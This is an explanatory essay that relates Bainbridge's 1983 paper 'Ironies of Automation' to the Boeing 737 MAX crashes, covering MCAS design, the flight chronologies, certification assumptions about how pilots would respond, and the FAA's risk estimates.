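# Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

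## Bainbridge's paper, the MCAS system and the three flights

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is a short paper about the people who run industrial processes that are mostly automated. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a sensor near the nose gave a false reading, and flight-control software that relied on it repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

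"Ironies of Automation" was published thirty-five years before the first crash, and aircraft were not its main subject. The pilots' situation connects the paper to the crashes. An automatic system that the two pilots had not activated went wrong, and they had a few minutes to work out what was happening and stop it.

### A short paper about process plants

Bainbridge presented a first version of "Ironies of Automation" in September 1982 at a conference on man-machine systems in Baden-Baden, West Germany. The control-engineering journal *Automatica* published the revised text, about five pages long, as a "Brief Paper" the next year. The paper deals mainly with process industries, such as power generation and chemical manufacturing, where operators in a control room keep a continuous process within limits. Some of its examples come from aircraft cockpits.

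*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), a tribute by the retired American accident investigator Strauch, places Bainbridge's paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in the United States. Investigators had found operator errors among the causes, and managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems altogether. Bainbridge was one of the researchers who explained why that would make matters worse. As a measure of the attention her paper received, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing it by November 2016, compared with 564 for an earlier influential article on flight-deck automation by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry.

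Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what might be expected. Her first example is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the human operator. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance and leave the rest to the operator, which in practice means watching the automation and taking over when it fails or cannot handle a situation. Most of the paper is about why people are likely to handle this takeover badly.

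The central paradox is that automation gives the operator, in Bainbridge's words, "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control". Someone who controls a process hour by hour practises the movements, uses what they know about the plant, and keeps track of its present state without special effort. Automation takes away this practice, but the operator still needs the same abilities when taking over. By then something is probably already wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have neither.

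"Ironies of Automation" makes several claims. Designers make errors too, and a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks nobody could automate, often with little thought about support for doing them. Manual skill fades without use (skill decay), so a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time they have to take over. Operators learn how the process behaves through use and feedback, so a generation that has only watched the automation may never acquire that knowledge. Operators also need a running knowledge of the current state of the process, which Bainbridge called working storage. This takes time to build up, so a person who is out of the loop, watching instead of controlling, does not have it when they must take over. People are also poor at monitoring. They cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour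 when very little happens, and they cannot check in real time a computer that is there because it decides better than they do. Finally, the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

An accident can bear out one of these claims and have no bearing on another, which is a reason for taking them apart.

Bainbridge thought a process should shut down automatically after a failure if shutting it down is simple and cheap. She gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that a person or machine must stabilize instead. If the failure develops slowly enough, she suggested, operators might "buy time" with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they no longer need to think about them. Airlines train their pilots in responses of roughly this kind, including one that is important to what follows.

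### Trim, the angle-of-attack vanes and the stick shaker

The tail of a 737 has a horizontal surface called the stabilizer, with hinged panels called elevators along its rear edge. Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators. Holding a steady pull through a long climb would soon tire a pilot, so the whole stabilizer can also pivot to an angle that maintains the aircraft's attitude without force on the column. This adjustment is called stabilizer trim. If the stabilizer is too far towards nose-down, the pilots can still hold the nose up with the elevators, but they have to keep pulling on the column.

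A cockpit indicator shows the stabilizer's position in units, from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17 (fully nose-up). At 4 units the stabilizer is parallel to the aircraft's centreline. The two accident flights took off with settings of 6.6 and 5.6.

Pilots normally trim with switches on the control wheel that drive an electric motor. Automatic systems can drive the same motor, and either pilot can also move the stabilizer by turning a large hand wheel beside the central console. The hand wheels turn whenever the stabilizer moves. Moving either of the two cutout switches on the console disconnects the motor, which disables both automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim and leaves only the hand wheels.

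Those switches are central to the runaway stabilizer procedure, the checklist for a stabilizer that moves when nobody has commanded it. The pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and the automatic throttle, set the switches to cutout, and trim by hand. The urgent steps are memory items, which pilots must carry out without reading them.

The angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. A 737 measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage, that swing to line up with the airflow. According to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the first crash from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, two separate devices inside each vane's housing measure the vane's rotation. One supplies the stall-warning computer on that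 side. The other supplies a unit that uses the angle to calculate the airspeed and altitude shown on that side's display and also passes the angle to the flight control computers.

The stall-warning computer activates the stick shaker, a motor with an off-centre weight that vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall. Each column has its own shaker, but the columns are mechanically linked, so both pilots feel the vibration when either shaker runs.

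A single faulty angle-of-attack vane can therefore cause several problems at once. It can set off a false stall warning and make the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. A high reading also changes the force a pilot feels in the column, through a system that adjusts the controls near a stall. On the 737 MAX, it could also activate MCAS, which pushed the nose down.

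### How MCAS worked

The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, and American regulators certified it in March 2017. Its engines have larger fans than the previous generation's, in redesigned housings. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found during preliminary design that the new engines tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack and mid-range speeds. Boeing responded with some aerodynamic changes and with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which extended an existing automatic trim function. It later expanded MCAS to cover low speeds.

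In the form in which Boeing first delivered it, MCAS went through this cycle:

1. It became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully up, and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. (Flaps are the panels that extend from a wing to give more lift at low speed, and pilots retract them in stages after take-off.) The threshold varied with Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.
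2. It moved the stabilizer nose-down. The size of the movement depended on the angle and the Mach number, and a single command could last about 10 seconds.
3. If the measured angle then fell below a second threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its original position.
4. At any time a pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel.
5. Using the switches also reset the system. If the measured angle was still high 5 seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS issued a new nose-down command.

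When the vane reads correctly, the nose comes down, the angle of attack falls, and MCAS restores the trim. If the vane is stuck or misaligned, the reading can stay above the threshold however far the nose drops, so MCAS can keep issuing nose-down commands until the pilots extend the flaps or cut power to the trim motor. Engaging the autopilot would also stop MCAS, but on these flights the autopilot either did not engage or did not stay engaged for long.

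The fifth step had a further consequence, which KNKT traces to an assumption that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft all the way back to neutral trim. If a pilot trimmed back only part of the way, the next command would start from a worse position. The first command on each accident flight moved the stabilizer by roughly two and a half units. At that rate, two commands without a pilot response would move it from an ordinary take-off setting of 5.6 almost to the nose-down end of its travel.

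On the 737, pulling the control column back normally interrupts electric nose-down trim. MCAS was supposed to trim nose-down when a pilot might be pulling back, so Boeing changed the switching. While MCAS was active, pulling back still moved the elevators but no longer stopped the stabilizer.

MCAS took its angle of attack reading from only one vane at a time. The 737 MAX has two flight control computers, one of which is active on each flight. The left computer is active first after the aircraft powers up, and the two then alternate between flights. Each computer uses the vane on its own side, and the original MCAS did not compare the two vanes' readings. Boeing accepted this design after a functional hazard assessment, the certification step that lists a system's possible failures and grades their severity. In that assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and counter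 an unwanted MCAS command.

Bainbridge mostly had in mind automation that controls a process while an operator watches and takes over when it fails. MCAS differed somewhat because it could act only when a pilot was already flying by hand, so the pilots controlled the elevators while the software moved the stabilizer against them. The flights help to settle whether her argument covers that arrangement.

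### Lion Air 043 and Lion Air 610

The same aircraft, a 737 MAX 8 of the Indonesian airline Lion Air, made the first two flights on consecutive days. Its captain's display had shown warning flags for speed and altitude since 26 October 2018. On 28 October, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left AOA vane. The replacement read about 21° too high, and the test after installation did not reveal the error.

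That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta as flight 043, with 182 passengers, two pilots and five flight attendants. A third pilot, who was off duty, sat in the observer's seat. The stick shaker started just after take-off, at about 14:20 UTC, and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. The captain compared the two pilots' displays, decided that his own was wrong, and gave the controls to the first officer.

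The nose-down commands began once the flaps were up. The first officer trimmed the nose back up, but a few seconds after he stopped, the stabilizer moved again. After three such movements, he said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain treated the problem as a runaway stabilizer and set the trim switches to cutout at 14:28. A few minutes later he restored power to the trim, and the nose-down trimming returned almost at once. He set the switches to cutout again, and the crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. They landed at Jakarta at 15:56.

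The captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light for the column-feel system, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. Overnight, engineers flushed part of the left air-data system, cleaned an electrical connector, and released the aircraft for service with the faulty vane still in place.

The aircraft took off again at about 23:20 UTC, early morning in Jakarta, as flight 610 to Pangkal Pinang, with a different crew and 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. The speed and altitude readings disagreed as before, and the first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed its radar showed.

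At 23:22:33 the flaps reached the fully retracted position, and automatic trim moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8 in about 10 seconds. The captain trimmed back for 5 seconds and called for the flaps to be extended again. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, a second automatic trim command began. The flaps then stayed out for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, though KNKT's record of the cockpit conversation contains no sign that the pilots knew this. The pilots retracted the flaps again, and at 23:25:27 the cycle of automatic trim and pilot correction resumed.

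For more than five minutes the captain countered each automatic nose-down command with nose-up trim, repeatedly returning the stabilizer to about 5 or 6 units, while the first officer searched for and then read out the checklist for unreliable airspeed. KNKT counted at least 26 of these commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots between the last flap retraction and the end of the recording. The NTSB, working from the preliminary data, counted more than 20 commands.

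At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take the controls. From then on the pilots' nose-up inputs were shorter than the commands they were meant to cancel, and the stabilizer moved towards its nose-down limit. The pilots never cut the power to the trim motor. The aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the Java Sea, killing everyone on board, and the flight data recorder stopped at 23:31:54, about eleven minutes after take-off.

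### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent MAX operators a bulletin. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, reproduces its text. The bulletin warned that false angle-of-attack data could cause nose-down trim in increments of up to 10 seconds. It said pilots could stop and reverse this movement with the trim switches, but that it might restart 5 seconds after they released the switches. It told crews to use the existing runaway stabilizer procedure. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive on the same danger. Ethiopian Airlines added both documents to its manuals.

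Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the fullest chronology. The readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes matched during the take-off roll but diverged at 05:38:44, shortly after lift-off. The left reading soon jumped to 74.5°, while the right reached no more than 15.3°. The captain's stick shaker started, and the speed and altitude on his display fell below those on the first officer's.

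Investigators disagree about why the left vane failed. The NTSB concluded that it had broken off after hitting a foreign object, most likely a bird, and complained in January 2023 that the Ethiopian report left this evidence out. The Ethiopian investigators pointed to electrical and flight-control faults in the months before the accident, which they said a bird strike could not explain. That may be true of the earlier faults, but a bird could still have hit the vane on the day of the accident. The sudden jump in the vane's reading after a normal take-off roll fits a vane that had just broken. A false high reading was enough to trigger MCAS, whatever had caused it.

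The captain, who was flying, tried twice to engage the autopilot and failed. A third attempt worked, and the autopilot stayed on for 32 seconds. During that time the crew began to retract the flaps.

The first MCAS command began at 05:40:00, with the autopilot off and the flaps up. It lasted 9 seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. By the end, the captain was pulling on the column with about 90 pounds (400 newtons) of force. He trimmed nose-up for about 2 seconds, which recovered only 0.2 of a unit. A second command came at 05:40:22. This time he trimmed for 9 seconds, which stopped the command early and brought the stabilizer back to 2.3 units, still far below its take-off setting of 5.6.

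The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They cut power to the stabilizer trim motor at about 05:40:38. Five seconds later MCAS issued a third command, but the stabilizer did not move.

The switches had stopped MCAS, but they had also left the stabilizer fixed in a nose-down position, so the pilots had to hold the nose up by strength. Over the next two and a half minutes they pulled with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pulled and sank when only one did. The engines were still near take-off thrust, and at 05:41:21 the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, setting off a warning that continued to the end of the flight. At 05:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said no and offered to try it manually. Nine seconds after the captain's question, the first officer reported that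 this was not working either.

By 05:43:11 the pilots had restored the electric power. The recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs, which barely moved the stabilizer. At 05:43:21, 5 seconds after the second input, MCAS issued its fourth command and drove the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0. The recording ends 23 seconds later, with the nose more than 40° below the horizon and the airspeed at 500 knots, and the crash killed everyone on board.

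## What Boeing left the pilots to do

If MCAS moved the stabilizer by mistake, Boeing expected the pilots to notice, hold the nose up and trim the movement out. Boeing relied on this when it argued that the aircraft was safe, but none of the three crews who met the fault responded quite as it had assumed. Bainbridge discusses such expectations at the start of her paper, where she writes about designers before she says much about operators.

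Bainbridge wrote that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate the operator. She identified two ironies in this attitude. First, designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Second, designers still leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate, an arbitrary collection to which they may have given little thought.

Bainbridge had no figures for designers' errors. She wrote that people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish it because the numbers were hard to interpret. Some kinds of error are reported more readily than others, and people disagree about where an error began. The MAX investigations produced an unusually full record of one set of design decisions, including internal emails and test notes, but they also produced disagreement about where the errors began.

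Bainbridge argues that how much a designer can reasonably leave to the operator depends on how fast a failure develops. If the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is enough. If a failure runs its course within seconds and without warning, even an operator with an up-to-date picture of the process could not help, so the process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever investment that requires. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

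Bainbridge's example of such a fast failure is in a pressurized water reactor, "rather than an aircraft". For slower failures, she wrote that operators can "buy time" with practised responses, but only if they rehearse them often and designers understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that the training covers every category. If a response takes more separate actions than a person can complete in the time available, the designer must automate some of them.

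### The pilot as a component

In November 2018, four weeks after the Lion Air crash, Boeing officials met with the union that represents American Airlines' pilots. One official rejected reports that a single failure could defeat MCAS. He said the "function and trained pilot are part of the system" and that Boeing had certified the two as working together. The exchange appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Ali Bahrami, the top safety official at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also told the committee's staff that pilots were part of the system and that the agency relied on them to do certain things.

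Boeing had taken this view in its certification work years earlier. The grades in a functional hazard assessment run from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic, and they determine how much the manufacturer must then prove about the design. To grade a false MCAS command, Boeing had to suppose something about what the pilots would do. The NTSB lists four of its assumptions:

1. Pilots readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
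2. Countering the failure does not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot acts immediately to reduce any increased control force, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. Pilots follow the procedures they have learned by heart to eliminate or mitigate the failure.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's regulations and guidance. In its flight test guide, for example, the agency told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would relieve a heavy control force at once, so that the force would not last "for any significant duration". But a manufacturer could assume a correct response only if it also showed that it had designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors.

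The first and fourth assumptions do not fit together well, because the first makes a special procedure unnecessary and the fourth relies on one. In KNKT's reconstruction, Boeing reasoned that pilots could counter a false command with the elevators alone and then trim to relieve the force, and that the cutout switches were available but not required. KNKT calls this incorrect. If the pilots trimmed back too little after each command, the error accumulated until the elevators could no longer counter it.

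The Lion Air 610 recording shows that the captain's behaviour partly matched the assumptions. He pulled back on the column within 2 seconds of the start of the first MCAS command, but did not use the trim switches until the command had run for its full 10 seconds. At the second command, he took 8 seconds to use them. KNKT's explanation is that he was reacting to the growing weight of the column, not to MCAS, and pulling harder is the natural response to that. US rules limit control forces to 75 pounds for short periods with both hands, and 10 pounds for long periods. The recorder showed 103 pounds on the column after the first officer had taken over and trimmed too little.

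### What the grade "major" permitted

Boeing graded an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as "major". It used this term for failures that had a remote probability and could reduce the pilots' control or the system's redundancy, or increase the crew's workload. KNKT reports that Boeing graded the same failure as "hazardous" in the wider range of conditions that an aircraft can reach outside routine flying.

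Because of the lower grade, Boeing did not have to carry out two kinds of analysis that are generally required only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask what happens if each component fails. In a fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. KNKT thinks a failure modes and effects analysis would have revealed the dependence on a single sensor.

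The grade also limited how likely a failure could be, to 1 in 100,000 for a major failure and 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one. Meeting the stricter limit generally takes two sensors. KNKT compared these limits with the MAX's record. By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 250 aircraft with two vanes each had flown a combined 500,000 hours or so, and one vane had given a false reading. That rate of one failure per million sensor-hours is acceptable for a major failure but ten times the limit for a hazardous one.

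This calculation is weaker than it looks because it depends on a single event in a young fleet. KNKT also cites Boeing's figures for the whole 737 family, which had 25 stick-shaker activations during or shortly after take-off in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. That is about 1 in 10 million flight hours, close to the limit for a hazardous failure. KNKT's more general argument, that a hazardous failure should not depend on one sensor, is stronger. The 25 activations also show that Boeing had reason to expect the fault.

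The grading was circular. Boeing could call the failure only major because it assumed that pilots would deal with it promptly. That grade meant the design did not need a second sensor, and without one the pilots were the only safeguard against a false reading.

Some of Boeing's engineers saw the difficulty. In December 2015 one of them, who was also authorised to act for the FAA in certification work, asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS undoing his trim during a low-speed manoeuvre, and the same engineer raised a concern about the repeated movements. In the discussion that followed, reproduced by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, someone asked what a faulty angle of attack would do. An engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so on the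 accident flights. Another engineer doubted that this was a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", much as happened at the end of Lion Air 610.

Participants in a review meeting on 22 June 2016 concluded that no redesign was needed. According to the notes, a false reading would also trigger other systems, such as the stick shaker, and MCAS was "small in comparison". Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had judged that a crew could manage repeated MCAS activation with well-understood techniques.

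### The simulator tests

Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots in an engineering flight simulator. Its engineers made the stabilizer move at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would, and pilots assessed how serious the result was. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and see the nose going down.

The engineers simulated the false command but not a faulty angle-of-attack reading that could cause it, so the simulator did not produce the stick shaker or the alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to an unintended MCAS command regardless of the cause. That would be reasonable if the cause had no other effect on the pilots. But according to the notes of the June 2016 meeting, Boeing staff knew a false reading would set off the stick shaker, and took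 this as a reason to worry less about MCAS.

In its 2019 report, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. The pilots on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how to consider several alerts together, and the NTSB was concerned that manufacturers had assessed other aircraft in the same way. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told a Senate committee that the process was still in use for current and future designs.

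In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported that no methods existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular system design, and that the methods for validating assumptions about pilots needed improvement. The NTSB later asked the FAA to develop such methods and then require their use, and changes to the certification rules followed.

KNKT also reports that Boeing's engineers simulated a false MCAS command only up to 0.6° of stabilizer movement, the system's original limit, although they later raised that limit to 2.5° for low speeds. The NTSB gives a somewhat different account, in which pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a moving simulator after the March 2016 change and left the hazard grade unchanged. The NTSB does not state how far the stabilizer moved in those sessions, so both accounts could be true if the pilots never flew a false command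 to the new limit.

The other gap concerned repeated false commands. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed them and judged a series no worse than a single command, because they assumed that the pilot would trim out each one completely. The tests did not cover what happens when a pilot trims out only part of a command.

### How fast a pilot reacts

KNKT reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within 3 seconds. The House committee's staff give the figure as 4 seconds. Both figures probably come from FAA guidance on automatic flight systems. As KNKT summarises that guidance, a pilot takes at least 1 second to recognise a failure, and testers should then wait at least 3 more seconds before starting to recover in a climb or cruise.

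The seconds in that guidance are a minimum delay, and the manufacturer has to show that a pilot who waits that long can still recover the aircraft. This is a sensible test of an aircraft, but it doesn't show how long pilots actually wait. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, looked for studies that supported the guidance on recognition and reaction times and found none. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes the panel's analysis that pilots in accidents may take significantly longer.

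How quickly a pilot responds to MCAS matters a good deal. According to KNKT, MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.81° in 3 seconds at its normal rate. A pilot who intervenes at that point has to undo about a third of a full 2.5° command, while one who only pulls on the column, as the Lion Air captain did at first, has to undo all of it.

Boeing had its own evidence that pilots could react slowly. On 1 November 2012 an engineer emailed two test pilots about recent simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the problem and reacted in about 4 seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether to design for the less severe rating, hazardous, and rely on training and knowledge of MCAS, or to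 "step up to catastrophic" because some pilots would be too slow.

Boeing chose to count on training and teamwork. It had found that typical reactions took about 4 seconds and that a reaction of more than 10 seconds was catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. Between 2015 and 2018 it recorded this finding in six versions of an internal document on MCAS's requirements. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of sharing these documents with the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he learned of the finding in 2020 while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff.

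The committee gives this trial a lot of weight, but it is limited evidence. It involved two pilots and an early version of MCAS. Boeing ran it only in wind-up turns, which are outside normal flying, and neither accident crew was in such a turn when its trouble began. The trial therefore does not show that a 10-second delay would have doomed either flight, but it does show that a professional test pilot, taking part in a hazard assessment, could take more than twice as long to respond as the guidance assumed. Teal told the committee he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. That is true, but the trial was evidence about how likely they were to intervene in time.

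The crew of Lion Air 043, who landed safely, pulled on the column within 2 or 3 seconds. They took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to decide to cut the power to the trim motor, and MCAS activated 12 times during that period. A single figure for "reaction time" combines the time needed to resist a movement with the time needed to work out what is causing it.

### The FAA's estimate of December 2018

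KNKT observes that the probability calculations in certification leave out human error, even though manufacturers often rely on the crew to mitigate a failure. Boeing treated the pilots as completely reliable. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had to quantify their reliability.

On 3 December 2018, FAA staff assessed the risk of leaving the MAX in service, using a standard procedure called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. They assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false MCAS activation. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019) describes this as 99 crews in 100 following the emergency directive and reacting successfully within 10 seconds, amid a "cacophony" of alarms. In its documents, Boeing called the failure catastrophic in a wind-up turn if the crew took longer than 10 seconds to react, though nothing indicates that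 the FAA knew this.

Even assuming so few crews would fail, the FAA estimated that an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its life if nobody fixed MCAS. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* puts the deaths from those accidents at 2,921. Sources disagree about the fleet's life. The House committee puts it at 30 years, which means a crash about every two years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at about 45. The FAA's procedure calls for at least a directive to operators when the figure is above 0.02, and the agency had already issued one in November.

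The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected by July 2019. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft, and said that similar analyses for other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. The committee's staff considered the assumption that 99 in 100 crews would cope a gross overestimate, because one of Boeing's own test pilots had been too slow. Bahrami defended the decision by again citing the pilots' role in the system.

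### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much depends on that one assumption:

expected accidents = flights × rate of false angle-of-attack signals × probability that the crew fails

KNKT assumed that a MAX flies about 2,000 hours a year, so a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would fly 288 million hours in 30 years. At the long-run rate for the 737 family, 25 stick-shaker events in 240 million hours, that fleet would have 30 false signals. At the MAX's own early rate, one faulty vane in 500,000 hours, it would have 576. The first figure overstates the danger because it includes every stick-shaker event as a possible trigger for MCAS, which read only one vane on each flight. The second is based on a single fault, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

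| Probability that the crew fails | Expected accidents at the 737 family's rate | Expected accidents at the MAX's early rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 58 |
| 1 in 2 | 15 | 288 |

At one accident per 100 false signals, the FAA's estimate of 15.4 accidents would imply about 1,540 false signals, more than either rate gives. The agency probably used a more elaborate calculation than this formula, or assumed a higher rate of faults, which would have been a cautious assumption about the hardware.

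The relevant period for the December 2018 decision was the few months until the fix. The world's MAX fleet had reached 387 aircraft by March 2019. If the FAA's 15.4 accidents are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, 387 aircraft flying for seven months would be expected to have about 0.024 accidents, or a one in forty chance of a crash. An official might accept that risk for a short time, although many would not. If 1 crew in 10 failed, the expected number would be 0.24. If half failed, it would be 1.2, and a second crash before the fix would be more likely than not. Assuming a 45-year life would lower all three figures by a third, but would not change the conclusion.

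Nobody had measured the crew's probability of failure. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he had once needed the same kind of number for a different aircraft problem. He asked several FAA pilots, whose estimates varied hugely, and settled on 1 in 100 as reasonable. According to the article, a different choice could have changed the result significantly. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after the crashes, found that the FAA's method did not fully account for uncertainty in its results. At best, analysts varied one input at a time. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the reviewers, so how it arrived at 1 in 100 in that case remains unknown.

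The flights provide a little evidence. Two of the three crews who met the fault crashed, but the FAA's figure was for crews who had received the directive, and only the crew of flight 302 had. One case cannot establish a probability, but this crash is some evidence against the FAA's figure, because it would have been very unlikely if only 1 crew in 100 would have failed.

The formula also needs data on pilots collected under the right conditions. Its last term has to be the probability that a crew fails given a false angle-of-attack signal, but Boeing's simulator tests concerned the probability that a crew fails when the stabilizer moves and everything else is normal. A broken vane sets off alarms as well as moving the stabilizer, so the second probability is likely to be lower than the first, and using it in the formula would underestimate the number of accidents.

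### How well the claims about designers fit

Bainbridge's claim about designers' errors fits the MAX very well, even if Boeing followed the rules. In a presentation to the FAA in December 2018, the company acknowledged that it had identified erroneous angle-of-attack data as a possible failure and not analysed it, "per Engineering judgment", and it reported no violation. The FAA's review in early 2019 found no violation either. These findings show that some of the error lay in the guidance. The people who write such guidance count as designers here because they help decide what the operator will have to do.

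Boeing's assumptions had to hold for nearly every crew, and even the one crew that coped took minutes to do what the safety case required in seconds. The pilots' actions did matter, and that crew's success raises a more serious objection, that the other two crews may have made the decisive errors. FAA officials took roughly this view in February 2019, when they told DeFazio the Lion Air crash was a "one-off" and, by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's account, concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

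Bainbridge's other irony, about leftover tasks, fits Boeing only partly. She was describing designers who distrust operators and leave them whatever proves impossible to automate. Boeing, if anything, trusted its pilots too much, and it left them a job that engineers could have at least partly automated, because the aircraft already had a second vane to compare with the first. KNKT notes that Boeing could have considered a design with redundant inputs but that the grade of "major" did not require it. Boeing left the task to pilots because the rules allowed it, which is less excusable than being unable to automate it. Bainbridge's description of the result still applies. Teal approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly, so he cannot have thought much about how pilots would handle either. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

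Bainbridge's rule about time is harder to apply, because each MCAS command ended within seconds but the whole emergency lasted much longer. From the first command to the end of the recording, it took more than nine minutes on Lion Air 610 and less than four on Ethiopian 302. Judged by its full length, the failure belongs with the slower ones, for which she accepted practised responses. Boeing did not meet her conditions for relying on them. KNKT found that the training for pilots moving to the MAX did not revisit the runaway stabilizer procedure, and Boeing had never analysed the failure that the procedure would have to cover. Only the 2012 trial suggests that MCAS could fail almost too fast for people to respond, and only in a steep manoeuvre. Her harshest conclusion, that nobody should build a process without a reliable automatic safeguard, therefore does not strictly apply to the MAX.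 Software that compared the two vanes could in any case have provided a partial safeguard by stopping MCAS from acting when they disagreed.

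## Manual flying skill

A pilot who had not cut power to the trim motor could survive a false MCAS command only by trimming against it by hand, perhaps many times in a row. Bainbridge would have expected pilots to struggle with this, because she thought automation weakens the manual skill of the people who must take over from it.

Bainbridge began with studies of process operators who had to move a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few control movements, and the process reached its new level smoothly and quickly. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them, "particularly the refinements of gain and timing". Gain is how large a control movement a person makes for an error of a given size, and timing is when they start and stop it. Someone who has lost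 these refinements still knows which way to push, but pushes too hard, too gently or slightly too late.

A former expert who has spent years monitoring automation may have only a novice's skill when taking over. Experts know what a movement will do before they make it, but an operator without recent practice has to wait and see. If the result is surprising, the operator may not be able to tell whether it comes from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy correction. Correcting their own mistakes also adds to their workload.

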